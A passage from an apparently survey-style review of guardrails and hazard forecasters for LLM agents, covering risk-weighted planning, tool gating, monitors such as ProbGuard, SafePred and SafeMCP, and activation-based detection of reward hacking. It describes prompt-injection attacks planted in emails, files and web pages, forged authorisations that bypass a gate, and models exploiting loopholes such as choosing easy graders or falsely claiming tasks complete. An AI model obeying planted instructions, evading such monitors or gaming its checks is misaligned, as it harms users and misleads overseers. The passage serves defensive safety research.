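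$$\text{score} = \text{number of steps} + \lambda \sum_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the penalty of the $i$-th tool. A safe route that is $k$ steps longer than a route with one high-risk tool becomes preferable once $\lambda$ exceeds $k/4$. The longest routes in the test had six steps, so a weight of 1.25 was always enough. Iyer and Babu say they chose 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step worse than two medium ones, although 3 would also do that. They note that only the product of penalty and weight matters, so the exact number is less important than it looks.

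After the search, a gate hides the next tool if it has a penalty above zero and the required authorisation is missing. For example, the email tool stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. The software looks for a trusted tool that can supply the missing authorisation, and if there is none, it requests outside help.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools. In 80 of them, they planted instructions in emails and files telling the agent to misuse a high-risk tool. The agent in the main test was a simple program that obeyed such instructions whenever the tool was visible. With all tools visible, every attack succeeded. When the software showed only the tools needed for the next step, regardless of risk, 25% of attacks succeeded, and none succeeded with the gate. Seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon gave the same result, 25%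 without the gate and none with it.

The attacks failed at every penalty weight tested because the gate hid the tool. The weight instead affected whether the agent could finish its work. At 0.5, the search chose the short, dangerous route in some tasks. The gate then withheld the tool and the agent got stuck, so it completed only 89% of tasks. At 1 and above, the search chose the longer route through authorisation, and the agent completed all of them.

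The figure is 25% for every model because the test put a dangerous shortcut in 20 of the 80 attacked tasks. When Iyer and Babu let the planted text forge an authorisation, attacks on the gated agent also succeeded 25% of the time. The protection therefore depends on the software having an accurate record of who authorised what.

### A penalty with a hard cap

Since enough value can outweigh any penalty, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, combine a penalty with a cap. In simplified form, their agent chooses actions to solve

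$$\max \sum_t \big[u(a_t) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Risk}(a_t) - \gamma\,\kappa(a_t)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Risk}(a_t) \le \rho_{\max},\quad \sum_t \kappa(a_t) \le B$$

Here $u$ is the action's usefulness, $\kappa$ is the money or computing resources it consumes, and $\gamma$ is the weight on that consumption. Every action must also pass yes-or-no checks, such as those for permissions, data access and human approval, even if its risk score is low. In the server example, a cap of 1.5 on expected cost would exclude plan A regardless of its value, and the weight would affect only the choice between plans B and C.

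The risk of an action is a sum over types of threat, $z$:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(a) = \sum_z q_z\, I_z\, \psi_z, \qquad \psi_z = \prod_m (1 - \epsilon_{z,m})$$

The first two factors are the threat's likelihood and severity. The third, $\psi_z$, is the share of the risk that remains after safeguards, where $\epsilon_{z,m}$ is the estimated effectiveness of safeguard $m$. If a harm of 100 has a 2% chance of occurring and two safeguards each stop half of such harms, the remaining risk is $0.02 \times 100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Multiplying the safeguards' effects assumes that they fail independently. If both rely on the same misleading description of a file and miss the same cases, the second adds nothing and the remaining risk is 1.

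The design has no safety budget, because the cap applies to each action separately and the limit on the total, $B$, covers resources, not harm.

In their evaluation, Tripathi and colleagues report that the system intervened in 94.8% of events that violated policy, while agents completed 86.9% of tasks. It also eliminated cases where an agent used up its resources without leaving usable output. These results are for the whole system, including its permission checks and approval rules, so they don't show how much the risk penalty contributed.

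### Agents that push a goal too far

Both of these designs need someone to list the possible harms in advance, which is difficult when the harm comes from the agent's own efforts to improve. For example, an agent that repeatedly rewrites a post to attract more engagement may make it more insulting with each version. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because the model drifts towards harmful behaviour during use, without further training.

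*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy as choosing the action with the highest reward minus side effects, $r(a_t, s_t) - e(a_t, s_t)$, which is the weighted objective with a weight of 1. However, the method never calculates that difference. The model first writes three to five safety rules for the task, such as not deleting protected files. It then generates several candidate actions, combines the best ones and alters the worst. A toxicity classifier or GPT-4o rates the initial candidates, and GPT-4o makes the final choice. If every candidate breaks the rules, the agent stops.

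Wan and colleagues tested four older models. In the engagement task, GPT-4's posts became more toxic over successive versions in 76% of runs, and LCO reduced this to 37%. Random fluctuation would make toxicity rise in about half of the runs, so the upward drift had disappeared. The simpler method of telling the model to put safety first did better than LCO on this measure for GPT-3.5 (42% against 46%) and Qwen2.5 (35% against 43%).

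In ToolEmu's simulated tool tasks, LCO reduced the rate of harmful over-optimisation from 22% to 7% for GPT-4 and from 33% to 6% for Llama 3.1. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because a second set of results in the same paper gives 0.7%, not 7%, for GPT-4 with the full method. The grader was also GPT-4, which is closely related to the model that selected the actions, so some of the improvement may reflect a tendency of both models to rate the same actions as safe. With the recommended three candidates, LCO made about five times as many model calls per task and took 9.3 seconds instead of 2.6.

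### When running out of resources ends the task

Stopping an agent limits further harm, but an agent that expects to be stopped may plan differently. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied this with survival bandits. In these problems an agent repeatedly chooses among uncertain options, adds each gain or loss to its resources, and has to stop when they reach zero. With resources $b$, it can lose at most $b$, so the reward it experiences is

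$$\tilde R = \max(-b,\ R)$$

The agent maximises its expected total and has no built-in attitude to risk, but the stopping rule creates one. With ample resources, the agent picks the option with the highest average payoff. With few resources and many rounds left, it plays safe so that it can continue. With few resources and few rounds left, it gambles, because someone else bears any loss beyond what it has.

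One example in the paper is an assistant talking to a user with limited patience. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of earning 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20, an average of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of earning 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, an average of 4.5. If the user has 10 units of patience left and one round remains, the agent counts both losses as 10. It therefore calculates averages of 8 and 9 and picks the detailed answer.

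Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 makes no difference to an agent that cannot lose more than 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a designer can instead steer the agent away from the bad outcome by rewarding an alternative, as long as the alternative shares no possible outcomes with the dangerous option. In the example, asking the user for more detail would qualify. Extending the agent's planning horizon can also make the safer choice more attractive.

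Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on a small gambling problem. Each model started with $1 and could choose a certain gain of $1 or an even chance of winning or losing $10. The game ended if the model ran out of money. Over three rounds, gambling first gives an expected final sum of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with the safe option. In this game, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gambled when prompted to think at length and played safe when prompted to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, played safe. With ten rounds, all five models played safe. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The prompt also asked for maximum expected returns, which encourages gambling in the three-round game.

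A safety budget can create the same incentive, even though it only shrinks, unlike the bandit's resources. If the only consequence of exceeding the budget is that the run ends, an agent with 2 units left near the end of its task has little reason to prefer a harm of 3 to a harm of 100. Software can remove this incentive by checking each action's full forecast harm against the budget before the action runs.

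### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Weights, tail shares and caps all reflect an attitude to risk, which somebody has to choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues examine this choice in three reports for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI. They contrast proxy agents with off-the-shelf tools. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, as a personal representative might. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool fixes or tightly limits its attitude to risk, and users choose from a small menu, as savers choose between cautious and aggressive investment funds.

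The difference matters because most people aren't neutral about risk. In one well-known set of lottery experiments, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition. An agent that maximised average results would often make choices its user would refuse.

Much of the dispute depends on whether a person's attitude to risk is valuable in itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver whose adviser secretly gambles the saver's pension and wins. The saver has lost nothing if caution is only a way of getting money. But if people also care about which risks others take on their behalf, the adviser has wronged the saver despite the profit, and an agent should adopt its user's attitude to risk.

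Copying a user's attitude to risk is harder to defend when other people bear the risk. A self-driving car that copies its passenger's aversion to being late might speed through traffic and endanger pedestrians. Developers may also share responsibility for what their agents do, which gives them a reason to set limits.

When the user's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak argues for assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A carpool driver needs the passengers' permission to drive with broken seat belts, but not to make them late by having the belts repaired. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule counts losses and neglects missed gains. An overcautious financial agent also harms its client by depriving them of a chance at gains they want. They conclude that preferring to err on the side of caution is itself a risk-averse choice.

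Users' attitudes to risk are hard to measure, which is a practical obstacle for proxy agents. Different lottery tests give the same person different degrees of risk aversion, and even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the test. Someone may also arrive at airports with little time to spare but be very careful with a pension. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore favour asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and matching them to one of a few ready-made profiles, which the agent can adjust for each area of life. They have not tested this scheme, and they call for research on whether users are better off with a matching profile or a different one.

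Existing designs already divide the choice between several parties. Iyer and Babu leave the weight to whoever deploys the agent, and suggest that a personal assistant could use a lower weight than a company's finance agent. Tripathi and colleagues apply the strictest of the security levels set by the platform, the team, the user and others. A user can therefore tighten the cap on risk but not loosen it, which protects third parties but leads to the missed gains that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe.

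## Forecasting hazards over the next steps

Weights, tail measures and caps all take a probability of harm as input. When danger develops over several actions, a score for the current action alone may reveal it too late or not at all. A forecaster estimates where the run is heading, early enough for the agent to change course. Researchers have built forecasters from counts of past runs, small neural networks, language models and the agent's own internal signals.

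### Counting past transitions

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns such a chain from records of an agent's past runs. One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

An expert first writes yes-or-no statements about the situation, called predicates. The stove rule needs three: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is one state, so $n$ predicates give at most $2^n$ states. The expert also rules out impossible states and moves. Software then translates the recorded runs into sequences of states and counts the moves between them. The estimated probability of moving from state $s_i$ to state $s_j$ is

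$$\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + k_i\,\alpha}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from $s_i$ to $s_j$, $n_i$ is the total number of moves out of $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of moves the expert considers possible. The constant $\alpha$, set to 1, smooths the estimate so that a possible move doesn't get a probability of zero just because it isn't in the records.

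A simplified stove example needs only three states. In "on", the stove is on and the agent is within the time limit. In "off", cooking has ended safely, and in "unsafe", the agent has broken the limit. The last two end the run. Suppose 30 recorded runs contain 90 moves out of "on", of which 60 stay there, 27 lead to "off" and 3 lead to "unsafe". After smoothing, the probabilities are 61/93, 28/93 and 4/93. From "on", the agent either finishes safely at the next step or stays in "on" and faces the same odds again, so its probability of staying safe is

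$$P_{\text{safe}} = \frac{28}{93} + \frac{61}{93}\,P_{\text{safe}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P_{\text{safe}} = \frac{28}{32} = 0.875$$

ProbGuard acts when $P_{\text{safe}}$ falls below a threshold $\theta$. It would act here at $\theta = 0.9$ but not at $\theta = 0.7$. Without smoothing, $P_{\text{safe}}$ would be 27/30, exactly 0.9, so ProbGuard would let the agent continue even at $\theta = 0.9$. With so few runs, the choice of $\alpha$ can determine whether ProbGuard acts.

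The monitor can halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The warning includes the rule at risk, the current state and the predicted probability, and the agent decides what to do. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent and 30 recorded runs per task.

| Response | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
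| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting it at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but about 87% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a finished task.

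Halting at $\theta$ amounts to a chance constraint. If the chain is correct, the probability of a violation is at most $1-\theta$, because the monitor immediately stops any run that starts below the threshold, and stopping other runs early can only prevent violations. The measured rates are all well under this limit (2.60% against 10% at the strictest setting). This argument works only if stopping is safe, which depends on the task. For example, stopping is unsafe if a robot halts before it can turn off a burning stove.

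Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator, whose control software uses no language model. At $\theta = 0.3$, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives. Its earliest warning across seven scenarios came 15.84 seconds before a violation, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before. The longest warning they report, 38.66 seconds, came at $\theta = 0.7$, but at that setting ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

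The chain can only represent hazards that the expert's predicates describe. With the three stove predicates, an agent that left the kitchen one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, so both get the same forecast. A new kind of task needs new predicates, and a new agent needs new recorded runs, since the counts describe how the old agent behaved. Thirty runs are also too few for precise estimates. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that a household task needs between 530 and about 100,000 runs to put the estimates within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. Even with that many runs, the guarantee wouldn't cover errors caused by a badly chosen set of states.

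The forecast also depends on how many steps it covers. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a Markov chain in which an agent's risk level can rise but never fall. Every run therefore ends in a violation if it continues long enough, so a forecast without a time limit is useless for telling runs apart. The same would happen in the stove example if cooking never ended and each step carried a 4/93 chance of a violation. The chance of a violation would be about 20% over five steps and about 99% over a hundred.

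Dhodapkar and Pishori forecast the chance of a violation over a fixed number of steps. They collected 357 runs on 40 tasks. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached even a mild level of risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In technical tasks, the chance stayed below 5% from every state, so one threshold on the risk level would not suit both kinds of task.

### A learned summary of the run

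*DreamGuard* replaces hand-written states with a world model, which predicts what an action will do before the agent carries it out. A language model converts the text of each observation and action into a list of numbers. A small recurrent neural network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run and updates it at every step. When the agent proposes an action, the network predicts how the action would change the summary and calculates two scores from the predicted summary.

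The immediate-hazard score, $p^{\text{haz}}$, estimates whether the action itself would cause harm. The other score, $p^{\text{pre}}$, measures risk that has been building up over the run. Training needs labels for both. A language model proposed which steps were hazardous, and two people checked its choices. For the accumulated risk, a step shortly before the first hazardous step $t^{\text{haz}}$ gets the target

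$$y_t^{\text{pre}} = e^{-(t^{\text{haz}} - t - 1)/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ sets how quickly the target fades with distance. With $\rho = 2$, the targets one, two and three steps before the hazard are 1, 0.61 and 0.37. Steps too far from any hazard get 0. The score therefore measures closeness to a hazard, and a value of 0.37 should not be read as a 37% chance of harm.

Single scores fluctuate, so DreamGuard calculates two averages of $p^{\text{pre}}$. One covers the whole run with decreasing weight on older steps, and the other covers only the most recent steps. It combines both with the immediate-hazard score:

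$$S_t = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - w_i\,p_t^{(i)}\big)$$

The $w_i$ are weights, and each product $w_i\,p_t^{(i)}$ is capped at 1. With all weights at 1, signals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 combine to 0.61, so several weak signals can produce a high combined score. This formula would give a true probability if the three signals were independent, but two of them are averages of the same numbers.

DreamGuard blocks the action if $p^{\text{haz}}$ reaches one threshold, holds it if $S_t$ reaches another, and otherwise lets it pass. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets both thresholds from scores on safe runs to target a chosen rate of false alarms.

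DreamGuard trained on runs from SafetyDrift. On held-out SafetyDrift runs, it intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.63 steps ahead, and raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe runs. These percentages match 26/27 and 1/27, so the test was probably small. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark of data leaks and other security failures that it had not trained on, it intervened before the first hazard in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. On AgentDojo, it raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe runs.

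In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 72.92% and a utility rate of 90.38%, the best combination among the guardrails compared. Each check took 25 milliseconds on average, fast enough to run before every tool call.

DreamGuard doesn't need hand-written predicates, but people still have to decide which steps count as hazardous, and the network learns only the kinds of danger in its labelled runs. Its scores also don't identify the hazard, so an agent that receives a "hold" gets no explanation that would help it find a safer route.

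### Predicting consequences in words

A language model can describe a consequence that nobody has labelled in advance. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses one as a world model for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the paper's example, an agent changes the computer's main Python installation to make a project run. The project works, but other programs that depend on the old version later break. A check on the current action alone would probably approve the change because it fixes an immediate problem.

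Before the agent starts, a language model converts safety documents into a list of structured rules and removes duplicates. The system also adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal. At each step, the world model receives the state of the screen, the proposed action, the user's request, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It writes a short-term prediction of how the screen will change and a long-term prediction of how the action will affect the task, such as whether it will create an obstacle the agent cannot undo.

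SafePred makes its long-term prediction as a single judgment from the current state. It doesn't simulate a chain of future screens, because errors would accumulate and an attacker could insert something new at any point.

The world model then lists the rules that the predicted consequences would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score $r_t$. The agent chooses among the proposed actions that score no higher than a threshold $\tau$. If there are none, the world model explains the problem and suggests alternatives, the agent revises its plan, and the cycle repeats up to a set number of times.

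In one test case, on-screen text instructed the agent to stop its task immediately, and the agent was about to obey. The world model predicted that obeying would leave the user's work unfinished, identified the text as an attack, and recommended continuing. A guardrail that could only halt the agent would also have stopped the task, as the attacker intended.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. OS-Harm is a set of desktop tasks involving attacks and the agent's own mistakes. In WASP, web pages contain planted hostile instructions. HarmonyGuard, the strongest comparison system, checks the current action against similar rules without forecasting.

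| Guardrail | OS-Harm: kept to the rules | OS-Harm: task succeeded | WASP: kept to the rules | WASP: task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Most of this improvement concerns immediate risks. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as involving long-term risk. The agent kept to the rules in 41 of these without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. The 35% success rate that the paper reports for these tasks is actually the rate for all 100. Subtracting the successes on the other 56 leaves about 11 out of 44, compared with 10 without a guardrail. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about delayed harm, and the researchers note that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations.

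SafePred also raised the average time per task from 78.5 to 232.6 seconds and nearly doubled the number of tokens used. HarmonyGuard was just as slow, so the delay comes from consulting a large model at every step, with or without a forecast.

SafePred's risk score counts only the predicted consequences that its written rules cover. Vague rules also caused errors. In some failed cases, the world model treated an attacker's text as an ordinary warning. The score measures how seriously an action would break the rules, so an unlikely violation may score the same as a near-certain one.

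### Removing tools before the agent chooses

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) forecasts hazards in the agent's next set of options. It runs on the server that supplies the agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. When the agent calls a tool, a language model predicts the resulting state and labels it safe, critical or unsafe. A state is critical if nothing has gone wrong yet but at least one available tool could cause a disaster.

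SafeMCP blocks a call that would lead to an unsafe state. It also predicts which tools would be dangerous in the next state and removes them from the list before the agent chooses again. For example, an agent with administrator access might switch off a firewall to keep its connection open. If the tool for switching it off is missing, the agent can open the one port it needs. Iyer and Babu's gate also hides tools, but it relies on a record of authorisations rather than a prediction.

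In theory, SafeMCP should keep only tools that have zero probability of leading to an unsafe state, but this would leave almost no useful ones. The model instead learns from examples of runs that went wrong which tools to remove.

In ToolEmu's simulated tasks, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety rate from 42% to 99%, while utility fell from 25% to 22%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 63% to 94% and utility fell from 54% to 42%. The training data used tools from ToolEmu, so these results show how well the model forecasts in a familiar environment. Wang, Ren and colleagues list transfer to new domains without local training data as an unsolved problem. A tool may therefore stay available in a state where it is dangerous if the model has never seen its effects.

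### Predicting what the agent will do next

SafePred and SafeMCP start from a proposed action and predict its effects. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, VANGUARD, to predict the agent's behaviour as well. It reads the user's request and the run so far, then writes a short account of what the agent will probably do next. In a second pass, the same model reads this account and labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

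A forecast can be accurate but leave out the detail that matters for safety. The training reward for a predicted summary $S_k$ therefore has two parts:

$$r_k = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Sim}(S_k, s) + \lambda\,u_k$$

$\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how closely the summary matches the true continuation $s$, and $u_k$ is the average reward of the safety judgments based on that summary. The reward depends mainly on whether the judgments are correct. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the main version. Raising it to 0.75 cut the average attack success rate on three benchmarks from 7.2% to 3.4%, but the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks the agent completed fell from 68.0% to 46.4%.

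Xiong and colleagues also tested VANGUARD without having it write a forecast before judging runs, and the average attack success rate was 12.3%. The rate was 7.2% with its own forecasts and 5.2% with a summary of what actually happened next. Its forecasts thus gave about 70% of the benefit of perfect foresight, and the remaining failures were mostly not caused by poor prediction. Each figure comes from one trained model and one evaluation.

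Early warnings were much less reliable. When VANGUARD could read only the first quarter of each run, the average attack success rate was 28.0%. It fell to 17.5% with half the run and 12.1% with three quarters.

The 75,180 training examples came from simulated runs, and GPT-5.5 labelled them, so VANGUARD inherits that model's standard for what is unsafe. Only the label "unsafe" stops the agent. The label "potentially unsafe" has no effect, however often it occurs, so the agent can take a long series of doubtful steps without being stopped. A safety budget would count each of those steps toward a limit.

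### Looking one screen ahead on a phone

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a forecaster for agents that operate a phone. The forecaster first screens the user's request and refuses obviously dangerous ones, such as "Factory reset my phone". For other requests, it reads the current screenshot and each proposed tap or text entry, predicts the next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. An "unsafe" label ends the run. The forecaster describes the next screen instead of drawing it because safety usually depends on what the screen does, and generating an image would be slow.

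Records of harmful phone use are scarce, so the researchers had a language model invent ten safe and ten unsafe cases for each of 100 popular apps. In one case, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt and the agent taps the checkout button. This is labelled unsafe because the next screen is a payment page and the user has not authorised the payment. Someone who thinks a request to buy a shirt includes permission to pay would label it safe, but the forecast of the next screen would be just as accurate.

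With Qwen3-VL-8B as the agent, SeerGuard raised the score from 0.191 to 0.596 on a combined measure of refusing dangerous tasks and completing harmless ones. Because SeerGuard predicts only the next screen, it cannot directly represent harm that appears several steps later, such as the broken programs in the Python example.

All four systems depend on a language model predicting correctly and on the agent or guardrail acting on that prediction. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that both can fail.

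### Signals from inside the agent

The forecasters described so far use only what can be observed from outside the agent. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) uses the agent's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it produces text. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a loophole without doing the intended task.

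They fine-tuned several versions of each model. "Control" trained on harmless examples, "Hack" on examples of reward hacking, and three others on mixtures of the two. A classifier learned to tell the activations of Control from those of Hack, and gives each token in the agent's reasoning a score between 0 and 1. The monitor also records entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token:

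$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1 and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

For each step, the monitor summarises both signals by their average, final value and trend towards the end of the reasoning. It adds facts about the situation, including the previous action, the amount of reasoning allowed and whether a loophole is available. Logistic regression, the method behind the learned score in NEXUS, turns these features into a probability that the next action will be risky.

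The main test was a text-based household game with added loopholes, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming an unfinished task was complete. The table gives results for three versions of the Qwen model and the Control version.

| Version | Average activation score | Steps that exploited a loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 10% hacking examples | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% hacking examples | 0.894 | 45.0% |
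| Hack | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The Hack version had the highest score but rarely used a loophole, while the version with 10% hacking examples scored below Control and exploited loopholes far more often. A score can mean different things partly because opportunities to cheat vary. An agent inclined to cheat can't choose an easy grader if there is none, so the same activation carries a different risk in a different environment.

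All versions played the game with the same loopholes, so opportunity doesn't explain the results in the table. A possible explanation is that the classifier learned to distinguish Hack from Control, so a high score means that the activations resemble those of the Hack version. That resemblance may reflect a general tendency rather than an imminent exploit.

Entropy and context helped flag a broad category of bad actions, including invalid moves and steps backwards. Wilhelm and Kao measured average precision, the share of flagged steps that are bad, averaged over possible thresholds. Random guessing would score 0.53, the share of bad actions in the data. Activation scores alone improved on this by 0.020, entropy alone by 0.102, and all features together by 0.164.

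For the exploits themselves, which made up 2.5% of steps, activation scores alone added 0.109. Including entropy raised the gain to 0.131, but adding context lowered it to 0.111. Flagging the fifth of steps with the highest risk according to activation scores would catch about 125 of the 184 exploits, but most of the more than 1,400 flagged steps would be false alarms.

This method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell model access usually don't provide. Someone also has to choose the kind of misbehaviour, collect examples of it, define the risky actions and select the features that describe the context. The forecast covers only the next action. The method is also poorly suited to honest mistakes, such as booking tickets for the wrong people after a vague request, because these may show no internal sign of cheating.

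## Whether forecasts make agents safer

A guardrail that forecasts harm could make an agent safer by warning of a real danger, or simply by interrupting the agent so that it has fewer chances to break a rule. Results for a whole guardrail, such as those Chen and colleagues reported for SafePred, don't fully separate these two effects. In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues examined the parts of such guardrails individually in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They varied how much power the forecast had over the agent, measured how often the forecast was right, and changed its content to see whether that mattered.

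### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

Zhao and colleagues ran the same agents in three settings. With no prediction, the agent acted as usual. With prediction as advice, the agent could call a tool to forecast the consequences of a proposed action and could choose whether to follow its forecast. With prediction as a gate, which followed SafePred's cycle of checking and revision, the agent could not skip the forecast and had to use the explanation it received to replace any blocked action. In the main experiment, one language model served as both agent and world model.

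The digital tasks came from a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*. It contains 210 tasks in areas such as finance, health care and office work. The requests are harmless, but the agent has access to tools and records that it should not use for the task. After each run, an audit checks for misuse of tools or records and for leaks of information. The safety adherence score starts at 100 and falls with each violation, and a separate score measures task completion.

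An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so it would score 100 for safety adherence. Liu and colleagues found that violations increase with the number of actions an agent takes. Their overall score multiplies safety adherence by a weighted sum that consists mostly of task completion, so an idle agent scores badly.

The household tasks came from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which has 161 simulated scenarios containing 388 safety risks. The simulator checks each safety condition at a particular moment. For example, a plate must be clean before the agent puts an apple on it, and the stove must be off after cooking. The main measure here is safe success, the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task and meets every safety condition. Stopping early counts as failure, so interruption alone cannot raise this score.

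### Mixed results

| Agent's model | Forecast | Digital: safety adherence | Digital: task completion | Household: safe success | Household: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 23.0% | 77.6% |
| | Advice | 73.4 | 84.4 | 24.2% | 77.6% |
| | Gate | 85.1 | 82.4 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | None | 69.5 | 88.1 | 20.4% | 96.2% |
| | Advice | 70.1 | 88.2 | 20.0% | 96.8% |
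| | Gate | 72.2 | 88.2 | 33.0% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | None | 64.4 | 85.7 | 28.3% | 98.7% |
| | Advice | 62.5 | 84.2 | 28.9% | 96.6% |
| | Gate | 74.5 | 77.3 | 21.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | None | 72.5 | 89.8 | 27.5% | 97.5% |
| | Advice | 75.1 | 83.3 | 22.0% | 95.0% |
| | Gate | 78.3 | 85.2 | 26.0% | 94.0% |

On the digital tasks, the gate raised safety adherence for all four models, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points. GLM's safety adherence rose the most, and its task completion also fell the most, by 8.4 points. Advice lowered safety adherence for Qwen and GLM and raised it for the other two.

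Some of these differences may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen with two other world models, each with its own baseline without prediction. The three baselines ranged from 76.8 to 78.8, so a difference of about two points means little. Advice lowered Qwen's safety adherence with all three world models, by 3.4 to 5.9 points, which makes that effect more credible. The gate raised safety adherence by 8.3 points when Qwen made its own forecasts, but by only 2.7 points with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.7 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

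The household results show no consistent benefit. The gate raised safe success by 12.6 points for Gemini, lowered it by 7.1 for GLM, and made almost no difference for the other two models. GPT-5.6 Terra never called the advice tool in the household tasks, but its safe success still fell by 5.5 points when the tool was available. Forecasts cannot have caused that drop, so it gives an idea of the noise in these results.

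The kind of danger may explain why gating helped less in the household. About three quarters of the safety conditions in IS-Bench require a follow-up action, such as turning off the stove. A gate that blocks dangerous actions cannot carry out a follow-up action that the agent has forgotten. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Gating also used about 850,000 tokens per digital task, 6.3 times as many as running without prediction. On household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many.

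Forecasts had little effect on safety partly because agents often ignored the forecasting tool or used it for reassurance. They consulted it in 25% to 47% of digital runs and at most 16% of household runs. After consulting it on a digital task, they changed their next action about 90% of the time, but the recorded rate at which unsafe actions became safe ranged from zero to 20%. In one run, an agent asked for a forecast because it was about to file a compliance report and could not undo the filing. The forecast showed no violation, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The audit then recorded a breach of an access rule.

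### High accuracy and missed harm

Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts on recorded runs, where they already knew which actions broke a rule. Seven models predicted whether the current action and later ones would break a rule. The forecasts covered up to six actions in digital tasks and three in household tasks, including the current one. Several models missed many more of the harmful actions when predicting beyond the current one, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable.

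Accuracy can hide missed harm when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and a forecaster gives these results:

| | Forecast harmful | Forecast safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Really safe | 10 | 940 | 950 |

The forecaster is right about 955 of the 1,000 actions, an accuracy of 95.5%. But it catches only 15 of the 50 harmful actions, a recall of 30%. A program that labelled every action safe would be 95% accurate and catch none of the harmful actions. Another forecaster might catch 45 of the 50 and raise 95 false alarms. Its accuracy would be only 90%, but it would miss 5 harmful actions instead of 35.

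A correct warning can also give the wrong reason, which may lead the agent to fix something harmless and leave the danger in place. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how often the forecast listed at least one of the rules the action broke. This rate also tended to fall for later actions.

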